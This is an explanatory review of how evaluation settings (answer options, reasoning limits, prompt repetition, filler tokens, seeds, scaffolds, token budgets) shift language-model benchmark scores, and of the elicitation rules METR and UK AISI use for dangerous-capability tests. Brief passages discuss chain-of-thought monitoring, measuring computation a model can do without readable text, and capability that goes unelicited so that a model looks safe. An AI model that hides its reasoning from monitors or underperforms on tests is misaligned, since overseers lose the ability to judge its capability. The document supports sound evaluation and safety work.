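In this example, the direct prompt has an elicitation gap of 20 points and the reasoning prompt has none. The model can produce an answer unaided 40% and 50% of the time, so the best score on the test overstates this ability by 25 points. The elicitation gap is based on the highest score across several settings, which makes sense only if all of them measure the same ability. Otherwise, the highest score will tend to come from the setting in which the test is easiest to exploit.

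### Is using the options a skill?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that success without the question is not always a flaw, because people who take exams also rule out options and check the remaining ones, which often requires knowledge of the subject. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks, with and without the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, the school science test, from the options alone. Reasoning significantly raised scores in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. This suggests that reasoning does not mainly help models exploit the options, since one would then expect it to help at least as often with the question hidden.

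Balepur and colleagues also read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models that had seen only the options. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked the "messiest" of the numbers. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, discarded false options or tried to guess the missing question. When they guessed the question and then chose correctly on ARC, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, though this reasoning passed three checks for that problem.

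A Ukrainian exam for judges shows how hard it is to separate legal knowledge from the use of clues in the answer options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 correctly without seeing the questions. In one item, a wrong option differs from the right one by a single word, "various" everyday transactions instead of "minor" ones, and only someone who knows the civil code would notice the error. Recognising the legal phrase takes legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can apply the law to a question. Reasoning is not enough to answer correctly without the questions, since DeepSeek R1 scored only 1.5 points above what it would get from its preference for certain answer positions. The wording of the options matters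 more than reasoning. On LEXam, another law test, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question, and models that saw only the options scored at chance.

Models can use some cues to pick the right option without any skill worth measuring. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, and 93% on GoldenSwag. Models had done worse on GoldenSwag when they were only prompted with the options. A model can hardly know how a story continues without reading the start, so these scores must reflect patterns in how the options were written.

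Whether the test format matters depends on the claim being made. If a product asks a model to choose among listed candidates, such as suppliers or possible diagnoses, the options-first score is the relevant one because the task is to compare candidates. A claim that a model can calculate a dose or answer a reader's question needs a test without options. The ranking of models may be the same in either format. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 news questions with and without options and found the same ranking in both formats, although GPT-5's score fell by about 15% without options. But DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 swapped places on the atmospheric problems, so evaluators need to check whether the ranking holds for each test.

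Showing the answer options can also lower a score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a test of what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. Removing the options substantially raised the scores of reasoning models, which had been generating justifications for the options instead of following the story. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.557 to 0.510. An evaluator who showed the options on that test would therefore have underestimated how much reasoning helps.

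## Scores with little or no reasoning allowed

So far, direct answers have mainly been a baseline for measuring what reasoning adds. Evaluators also measure them for their own sake, partly because reasoning takes time and money. Marie (2026) notes in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* that reasoning versions of models often write 10 to 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. A company that needs millions of quick replies wants to know how well a model performs without reasoning.

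The other reason is oversight. People can read a chain of thought and may notice a model planning something harmful, but they can't read what it computes between tokens. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step work a model could do unseen, based on the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. That limit depends on the model's architecture. A score without written steps shows what a trained model achieves within it.

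### Ways to stop a model from reasoning

| Method | What the evaluator does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Asks for the answer alone | The model writes out steps anyway |
| Output limit | Ends the reply after one or a few tokens | A reply that begins "The answer is" stops before the answer |
| Pre-filled answer | Writes the start of the reply, such as "Answer:", and lets the model continue | Some providers do not allow it, and the model may still reason after the opening |
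| Provider setting | Turns the reasoning channel off | The model reasons in its visible reply or in code comments, or the setting does not fully work |

Any remaining reasoning raises the score, and lost answers lower it. Even a provider setting can leave some reasoning on, as it did for GPT-5 in Preet and colleagues' logs. The earlier checks on reply length, token counts and unreadable answers therefore apply to all four methods.

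Leftover reasoning is common in "instruct" models, which developers market as answering without long reasoning. On the AIME mathematics competition, a small Qwen3 instruct model from July 2025 scored nearly 30 points higher than the first version did with thinking turned off. Marie found that the newer model writes thousands of tokens of self-questioning and partial attempts before it answers. This supports the earlier suspicion that the larger Qwen3 model from the same month did so well on Connections because it had learned to reason in its visible reply.

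Marie then tested several instruct models on AIME questions with a stricter prompt and various length limits. Many had to write out a lot of reasoning to solve the problems, and the amount varied widely, so "non-thinking" scores are hard to compare without token counts.

### Forcing DeepSeek-R1 to guess

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, used pre-filling to get immediate answers from DeepSeek-R1. They started the reply with a reasoning block containing only the sentence "Let me answer him without thinking more", closed the block and added "Answer:". On one AIME problem, R1 guessed about 20 this way, but found the correct answer, 211, when it could reason.

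Researchers forced R1 to answer each question immediately, collected 64 answers using several templates, and scored the most common one. R1 solved 1 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (3.3%) this way and 23 (76.7%) with reasoning. On a test of counting letters in words, with prompts in Chinese, it scored 55.8% when answering immediately and 99.2% with reasoning. As with Llama on GSM8K, R1's immediate answers are a poor guide to what it can solve.

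The guesses do seem to be related to how the model reasons. R1 wrote 24% to 42% more tokens on the half of the questions where its guesses were further from its final answer. In the two model and task combinations that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the model took about equally long to reach its first answer whether its guesses were near its final answer or far from it, and it wrote the extra tokens afterwards, when it went back over its work. This is some evidence against the explanation that hard questions cause both bad guesses and long reasoning.

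### Answering through the choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, designed a test in which the model has to solve a problem before it writes its first word. For example, it might have to respond to an unrelated task in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller. The language of the reply shows the model's answer to the problem. The test had 4,000 items in eight areas, including arithmetic, cause and effect, and other people's beliefs, and it limited replies to ten tokens. Hagendorff and Fabi excluded reasoning models, which could have worked out the right language before replying.

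GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models, at about 75%, followed by Grok-2 at 67% and Llama 3.1 405B at 66%. Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5%.

The correct language was never English, so the score also depends on how readily a model switches languages. A model that ignored the problem and chose at random would score 50%, so Scout's much lower score must come largely from replying in English by default. Hagendorff and Fabi ran a smaller control in which English was always correct, and the models averaged 86.5%, which rules out that they switched languages whenever a prompt mentioned another one. But a model that always replied in English would score 100% on the control, so the two scores have to be read together. Any model that ignores the problem would average 50% across them. Scout would average only 56% even with a perfect control score, while GPT-4.5 would average about 81% if it matched the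 86.5% on the control.

A further test with increasingly large sums has the same weakness. The prompt told the model to respond in English if two numbers added up to a stated total and in another language otherwise, but the stated total was always wrong. GPT-4o mini scored 85.8% on this test, compared with 39.9% on the main test. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that the model used a shortcut. An obvious one is to switch languages every time without adding the numbers.

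### Competition mathematics without written steps

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured ordinary mathematical ability more directly. He gave models ten solved examples and told them to reply immediately with only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also pre-filled the reply with "Answer:". The other providers' models did not support this, so he put the word at the end of the user message, which gives weaker control over the reply.

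Greenblatt first had to find problems the models had not memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without reasoning on past AIME problems and two other well-known sets, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. That pattern suggests the model was recalling answers, since a model working them out should fail more often on harder problems. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems, largely from a US middle-school competition and Hungarian high-school competitions. Accuracy on these problems fell as difficulty rose, as expected.

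The table shows accuracy when the problem is stated once, when it is stated five times, and when it is followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

| Model | Stated once | Stated five times | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
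| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |

Performance with little or no reasoning has improved considerably but unevenly. Scores in the first column more than double from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.2 scores below the older Claude Opus 4. The Gemini result warrants some caution because Preet and colleagues found no setting that stops Gemini 2.5 Pro from reasoning, and Greenblatt gives no token counts for it.

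Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for AIME. With each problem stated five times, the model solved about half of those it had estimated at 3 to 4 minutes. Repetition increased the estimated length of problems that models could solve by a factor of about 1.3.

With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems. This is 45 points higher than its score without reasoning when the prompt stated the problem once, and 39 points higher than when the prompt stated it five times. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do without written steps should compare the two no-reasoning prompts on a separate set of questions, then use the better one for the measurement.

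### Why meaningless tokens can help

Repeating the problem can help because a token can use information only from earlier tokens, and every token in the second copy can use the whole first copy. Filler tokens give the model more room for parallel computation but no written steps to build on.

Another explanation would be that the prompt encouraged the model to try harder, since it announced that the filler would give "extra space to process the problem". In reply to a reader, Greenblatt varied this wording for Opus 4.5:

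| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, announced as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, announced as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler, not announced | 50.4% |
| Announcement, but no filler | 45.8% |

The gain depends almost entirely on whether the filler is present, regardless of what the model is told about it. Dots and placeholder Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

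Older models did not benefit from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with it as without it, which matches Greenblatt's result for GPT-3.5. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while stating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. The added numbers may have interfered with the arithmetic, but confirming this would require reading the model's wrong answers.

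### Repeating the prompt: two conflicting results

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Giving the whole prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly lowered it in none. But Preet and colleagues found that repetition lowered the average score of eight models by 1.15 points.

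Part of the contrast comes from the choice of tests. Two of Leviathan and colleagues' tasks were lists of names designed to show the benefit. In one, the model had to give the 25th name on a list, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. They also ran each multiple-choice test with the options before the question, so the model first read the options without knowing what they were for. These two groups make up 35 of the 70 combinations. But repetition also helped with some ordinary prompts. Even if all 35 of those combinations were wins, at least 12 wins came from the other 35, where chance would produce about two at the significance threshold they used.

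The two studies also have no models in common. Preet and colleagues tested eight from Meta, Mistral and IBM, and the benefit varies considerably from model to model in Greenblatt's table. A count of wins is also a poor measure of how large the gains were. Running the same repeated prompts on both sets of models would show whether the models or the questions explain the disagreement.

The effect of repetition may also depend on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) repeated only the question on three question-answering datasets and found no effect.

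The two studies largely agree about models that reason. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step answers, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. They point out that a model often begins its reasoning by restating the question, which makes a second copy in the prompt redundant. Padding the prompt with full stops did not help in their tests, whereas filler dots helped Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's. Leviathan and colleagues used older models, and one of them, GPT-4o, did not benefit from filler in Greenblatt's test either.

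### Allowing some reasoning

An evaluator can also allow a limited amount of reasoning, but simply asking the model for that amount works badly. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 433 reasoning tokens when asked for 256, and 667 when asked for 512. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B to keep within limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Its median reasoning length on GPQA Diamond stayed between about 3,700 and 3,900 tokens whatever the limit.

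Cutting the reasoning off from outside is more reliable. Carlon and colleagues stopped each run at a fixed point, closed the reasoning block and took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished, they kept its own answer. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on 500 MMLU-Pro questions rose steadily with the allowance:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy |
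|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No limit | 76.8% |

The partial reasoning contained useful information. When Carlon and colleagues replaced it with reasoning about another question, accuracy fell by an average of 18 points across several stopping points.

### Shorter reasoning and earlier answers

Suppose a model normally reaches the right answer after 600 tokens and then checks it until token 1,000. One instruction makes it skip the checking, and another makes it reach the answer after 400 tokens. Both shorten the reasoning, but if the evaluator stops every run at token 500, only the second improves the result.

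Carlon and colleagues made this comparison with real prompts. A prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 12% to 17%, but at the same stopping point, accuracy on the two tests changed by only −0.9 to +2.0 points. Much of the reduction therefore came too late in the reasoning to improve an early answer.

A second prompt, with instructions to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% when reasoning was stopped at 512 tokens. Some of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs that had finished with the right answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But the prompt also added 2.7 points in the 2,476 of 4,000 pairs where neither run had finished. These pairs account for about 1.7 points of the 3.1-point overall gain measured when both runs had the same wording at the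 moment of answering, so roughly half of that gain came from better unfinished reasoning. With a stop at 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could be due to chance.

OpenAI trained low, medium and high effort settings into its GPT-OSS models. With a limit of 512 tokens, low and medium effort beat high effort by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of that lead came from questions where the lower setting had finished and high effort was still reasoning. Questions that neither setting had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. High effort can be more accurate if it is allowed to finish, so a tight limit can reverse the ranking of a model's settings.

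The ranking also depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. Carlon and colleagues compared each completed low- or medium-effort run with high effort stopped at the same length. The lower setting chose the right letter more often in all eight comparisons. But it was often extremely confident when wrong, giving the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of all its answers. High effort did better in all eight comparisons on log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident errors. The probability method that Miller recommends for reducing noise can therefore lead to a different conclusion from counting right answers.

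### Less reasoning or a spoiled answer

Cutting reasoning short sometimes gives a worse score than allowing none. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, measured how many tokens four models used without a limit, then allowed them 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount on AIME problems. With 50% of its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a chain of thought and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. With 10%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with a chain of thought and 67% without. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a chain of thought at 10%.

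Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain of thought misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that many replies ended before they contained an answer, and the paper does not report whether the models had a chance to answer after the cut. Let F be the share of runs that finish within the limit, a their accuracy, and u the accuracy of the unfinished runs if the evaluator asks them for an answer. Then

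score without asking for an answer = F × a

score after asking for an answer = F × a + (1 − F) × u

If a fifth of the runs finish with 85% accuracy, the first score is 17%, the same as DeepSeek's. If the unfinished runs would have been right 40% of the time, the second score is 49%. The first score is lower in this example because the evaluator counted four-fifths of the runs as wrong without asking for an answer, not because the partial reasoning did any harm. Carlon and colleagues asked for an answer when reasoning was cut off, and 512 tokens of reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's score by almost 10 points.

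The results with code also fit this explanation. At limits of 30% and 50%, Gemini scored 43% and 47% when it reasoned in code, but 0% when it reasoned in comments. Most of the successes were probably short programs that the model had finished, because Su and colleagues got the code answers by running the programs, and a program that breaks off halfway usually produces no output. They propose instead that half a program still conveys its purpose.

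The scores without reasoning are doubtful too. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% on AIME, far above the 3.3% that DeepSeek-R1 got in Dang and colleagues' test, but no more than 10% on HMMT, another competition. V3.2 may have memorized AIME answers, as Opus 4.5 apparently did, or it may have reasoned anyway, since only an instruction prevented it from doing so. Either would make cut-off reasoning look worse by comparison.

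Evaluators can avoid losing answers by reserving part of the reply for them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) sets a lower limit on reasoning than on the whole reply, and the software closes the reasoning block when the model reaches that limit. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes the same method for programming tasks. With a suitable limit, Qwen3-8B and two other small models did better than when their reasoning was left to run, while OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. However, these models could write freely after the block closed, so some may have continued reasoning in the answer.

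The number of tokens a model can generate after its reasoning is cut off can also change the conclusion. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes an experiment that restarted models from partial reasoning to find when they became able to solve a problem. With 1,024 further tokens, Ministral 3 seemed to make breakthroughs partway through its reasoning. With 4,096, it could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of that reasoning, so the apparent breakthroughs resulted from the smaller allowance.

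## Re-run scores and tests for dangerous capability

Outside evaluators have to choose settings for models that someone else trained. Some re-run published tests to check whether one model is better than another. Others test models for dangerous capabilities, where too low a score can make a dangerous model look safe. The best settings for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

### Moving the instruction in a re-run

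In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested 20 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four were Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning, and nearly all the rest were versions of those four with further training. Each model answered the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems 64 times with the question followed by an instruction to think step by step, and 64 times with the instruction first. The instruction kept the same role in both positions.

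It changed the scores of DeepSeek's four models by at most 2.0 percentage points, and the largest change among all 20 models was 3.0 points. Chance can explain changes of that size. The smallest DeepSeek model's 64 runs on AIME 2024 have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 5.9/√64, or 0.7 points. The difference between two such averages has a margin of error of about 2 points. If the other models are equally noisy, about 2 of the 40 comparisons (20 models on two tests) should exceed 2 points by chance, and three did.

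Zhu and colleagues infer a small effect because most of the changes were larger than those from repeating a run with identical settings. But on AIME 2024, 18 of the 20 repeats matched the original score to the first decimal place. Independent repeats would differ by about 0.8 points on average, so the software probably made the same random choices both times. In that case, the repeats are little help in estimating how much scores vary by chance.

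### Changing only the random seed

A seed is the number the software uses to generate its random choices of tokens. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues picked 16 seeds and ran every question 16 times with each. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 41.7% with its worst seed and 65.0% with its best. The 14-billion-parameter model got 58.1% with its worst seed, so the smaller model could outscore it, depending on the seeds.

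The averages of 16 runs varied more than they should have because repeating a question with the same seed mostly reproduced the same answers. With every seed, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores stopped changing after one or two runs, so each average was about as informative as one or two runs. Evaluators who average many runs to reduce noise therefore have to vary the seed between runs.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and varied other settings. These included temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and top_p, which restricts the choice to the most likely ones. The table gives the largest differences from both studies.

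| What changed | Study | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before or after the question | Zhu and colleagues | 3.0 pp |
| Version of the AIME problems | Zhu and colleagues | 3.9 pp |
| Order of the option letters on GPQA Diamond | Zhu and colleagues | 16.0 pp |
| Seed, reused for all 16 runs | Zhu and colleagues | 23.3 pp |
| Seed, one run each | Hochlehnert and colleagues | about 15 pp |
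| Temperature | Hochlehnert and colleagues | about 15 pp |
| top_p | Hochlehnert and colleagues | about 8 pp |
| Computer cluster | Hochlehnert and colleagues | about 8 pp |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first compares two positions while the seed rows compare the best and worst of 16 or 20 seeds, which are bound to lie further apart. Even so, two single runs of the smallest DeepSeek model with identical settings would differ by about 7 points on average, more than any model's score changed when the instruction moved.

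Chance also accounts for part of some of the other differences. With ten runs per setting and the same noise as in Zhu and colleagues' data, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest averages for 11 temperatures, and about 4 points for five computer clusters.

In their default setup for GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues always made the correct answer option A. Most models scored lower when the correct answer's position was random. The fixed position may partly explain why their default scores for DeepSeek's four models are 2 to 7 points above DeepSeek's own.

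### Templates, token limits and vanished gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared three prompt formats: a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template, the template without the instruction, and the bare question. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both the template and the instruction, and consistently lost accuracy without the template. Lowering the token limit reduced scores, especially on problems that needed long solutions. Replies that came close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.

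They then re-ran published models on the same hardware and software, using each model's own template and tuning temperature and top_p for each model. Several claimed improvements disappeared. Open-RS is a set of three models made by giving DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model extra training. Its developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests. In the re-run, DeepSeek's original scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. With ten runs each, the margin of error on these differences is about 5 points.

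Other improvements remained in the re-runs. DeepScaleR, another further-trained version of the same model, scored 37.0%. OpenThinker scored 30.5%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it started from scored 12.3%. Re-running the original and further-trained models under controlled conditions therefore separated the large effects of training from differences that settings or luck could explain.

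Zhu and colleagues conclude from their own re-runs that anyone who claims a new model beats an old one should run both under identical conditions instead of copying the old model's official score.

But even a careful re-run can't make every setting identical. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave most models 32,768 tokens but limited those built on Qwen2.5-Math to 4,096, the most their architecture allows. Limiting every model to 4,096 would have cut off the other models' reasoning.

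### A separate prompt for every model

The re-runs kept the wording of the prompt largely fixed. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) instead had a program rewrite the prompt for each model, as companies often do when building a product. They tested five anonymous models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks, such as routing customer queries and extracting data from delivery notes. The program used GPT-4o to suggest changes to the instructions and kept a new version only if it scored higher on a validation set. The final scores came from separate test questions, so picking the best prompt did not inflate them.

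Optimising the instructions changed which model came first on both benchmarks. With the original prompts, Model B led on GSM8K and Model C on MMLU. After optimisation, Model D, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, led on GSM8K and Model B on MMLU.

Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. Five models form ten pairs, so on average about six pairs kept their order and four switched, compared with the five and five expected if the rankings were unrelated.

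Some of those switches may be noise. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation to see how much its results vary, and models with nearly equal scores can swap ranks after a tiny change. On OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science, the models already did very well and gained little from new prompts, yet the rankings before and after were almost unrelated (τ = −0.11). None of the models tested was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to models of late 2026.

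Better prompts can also correct failures that have little to do with knowledge. On the delivery notes, Model B returned empty values with the original prompt but filled them in with the optimised one.

Rankings can be more stable when evaluators change the scaffold, the program that gives an agent its tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores shifted but the order of the models stayed much the same. In Starace's own tests, with reasoning off, the choice among three scaffolds changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 points on the harder GAIA tasks. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and the difference is 14 points if those runs count as failures. One of the scaffolds also had different web tools, so not all of the difference comes from how it organised the work.

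When the spoiled runs were left out, Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks than Anthropic's two smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Evaluators therefore can't assume that elicitation will matter less as models improve.

### A low score in a test for danger

An evaluator who tests for dangerous capability wants to know what a model could do for someone who tries hard to use it. A high score shows that the model has the ability, even if the prompt was poor, provided the model had not memorised the answers. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it.

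The difference can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Starace cites results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. These tasks are not dangerous, but if a safety rule took effect at 50%, the model would have been below the threshold in the first test and above it in the second.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has the clearest numbers from security testing. AISI gave agents different token budgets for a set of cybersecurity tasks. A token budget covers everything an agent writes, including its reasoning and its use of tools. AISI then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

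| | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Best models at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The small budget was most often too small for long tasks, which need more tokens. Across AISI's data, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human takes, or somewhat more slowly. If running out of tokens had been the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large should have extended the horizons at least 20-fold. They grew only six- or sevenfold, so the models must also have failed for reasons that more tokens did not fix.

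The token budget also affected estimates of progress. Newer models made better use of extra tokens, and the trend in time horizons over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing all models with the same small budget therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones.

More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, much like the scores on short multiple-choice questions in Preet and colleagues' tests. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

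### What evaluators require

METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, wrote one of the more detailed sets of rules for elicitation. The rules are meant to help estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, including fine-tuning, because someone who steals the model or a determined user might improve it. An agent must at least be able to write a chain of thought, use a command line and manage tasks longer than its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators should use the one that scores highest.

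The evaluators first improve the setup on a set of development tasks, then measure performance on separate test tasks. METR sorts the remaining failures into three groups:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or the software cuts off the instructions | Fixes it even during the final test, or counts the run as a success |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fixes it during the test, or tries to fix it on the development tasks and accepts what remains |
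| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development tasks and accepts what remains |

These rules are designed to favour a high score. A refusal counts as spurious because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it, and evaluators may not choose which runs to repeat or exclude in order to lower the total. That suits a test for dangerous capability, but it would distort a comparison between models if their evaluators were not equally generous.

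METR also guards against scores that are too high. If a model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, its setup may fit only the development tasks. METR also recommends looking for signs that the model has memorised a solution. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise tells researchers to fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that could raise the score, including chain of thought. It also calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of techniques that failed. AISI uses elicitation to model different kinds of attackers, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group can't get the same performance from a model. Specifying the attacker gives evaluators some idea of how much effort to put into elicitation.

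Spurious failures are easy to miss in a table of scores. UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 agent transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use.

Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on the company's statements about elicitation and the model's tools and access. A developer usually knows best which settings suit its model, but it has an interest in the result.

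Developers also set thresholds in their own reports. According to METR (2026), the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 compares the model's results on AI research tasks with scores a human reached in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Whether the model reaches such a threshold can depend on how much it is allowed to spend.

### Identical, recommended or strongest?

The main choices answer different questions.

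| Question | Settings |
|---|---|
| Which model does better under these exact conditions? | Identical for every model |
| How well does the model work as its developer intended? | Those the developer recommends |
| What could a determined user get out of the model? | The strongest the evaluator can find |

Zhu and colleagues favour identical conditions because different settings then can't explain a difference in scores. They also want evaluators to report a stable average instead of peak performance that users may never see. Sadjoli and colleagues reply that a single prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. A company that will tune its prompt anyway needs to know which model is best after tuning.

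One argument for identical settings is that tuning makes the score depend on the evaluator's effort. Starace cites METR's research on time horizons, where the team spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. If one team tests its favourite model with a carefully built scaffold and another tests a rival with a poor one, the difference in scores is partly due to the scaffolds.

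One possible compromise is to put equal effort into optimising each model's prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues used the same optimiser and number of training steps for every model, and the resulting prompts differed. This procedure may still suit some models better, for example because GPT-4o wrote all the suggestions. It also takes more compute than running one prompt.

Using a developer's recommended settings is an easier way to account for how it trained its model. Zhu and colleagues did this for temperature and top_p but kept the prompt the same, so a re-run can follow recommendations for some settings and hold others fixed. When a developer recommended no values, Zhu's team used those for the model it had built on, or the software's defaults. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned temperature and top_p themselves. Recommendations can go out of date, as DeepSeek's advice against system prompts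 did when it revised R1. They are also not enough for a test of dangerous capability, because an attacker has no reason to follow them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators always mark replies in the same way, but vary the prompts and settings if they want to know what each model is capable of. If they want to predict how a product will perform, it recommends prompts that resemble real use. It also recommends that they record every change they make while improving a prompt and how it affected the result.

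This division resolves much of the dispute, but only if readers do not rank scores from the strongest settings alongside scores from ordinary ones or treat a score from a shared prompt as evidence that a model is safe.

### When to stop searching

The search for the strongest settings has no natural end. METR cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A score with unlimited attempts would be a poor measure of the performance an ordinary user could afford.

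METR compares several ways of handling this. Evaluators can fix the budget, which is simple but misleading if the score is still rising at that point. They can raise the budget until the score levels off, but some scores never do. Or they can report a curve of scores against budget, which gives the most information but requires more runs. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

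A fixed budget can still be useful for comparing models. If a larger budget let all of them solve nearly every task, their scores would be too similar to distinguish them. Cost also matters because outside evaluators often have limited resources, according to the International Network.

Even the highest score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Starace reports that METR treats its own time-horizon figures this way. Fine-tuning on examples of good work does not remove the problem. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do better with strategies unlike a human's than by imitating human demonstrations, and that the training may need more examples than the evaluator has.

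Evaluators who want to argue that a model is safe therefore have to add a margin for abilities they failed to elicit. METR asks them to declare that the margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. It also proposes that a second team check the declaration afterwards by trying to raise the score.
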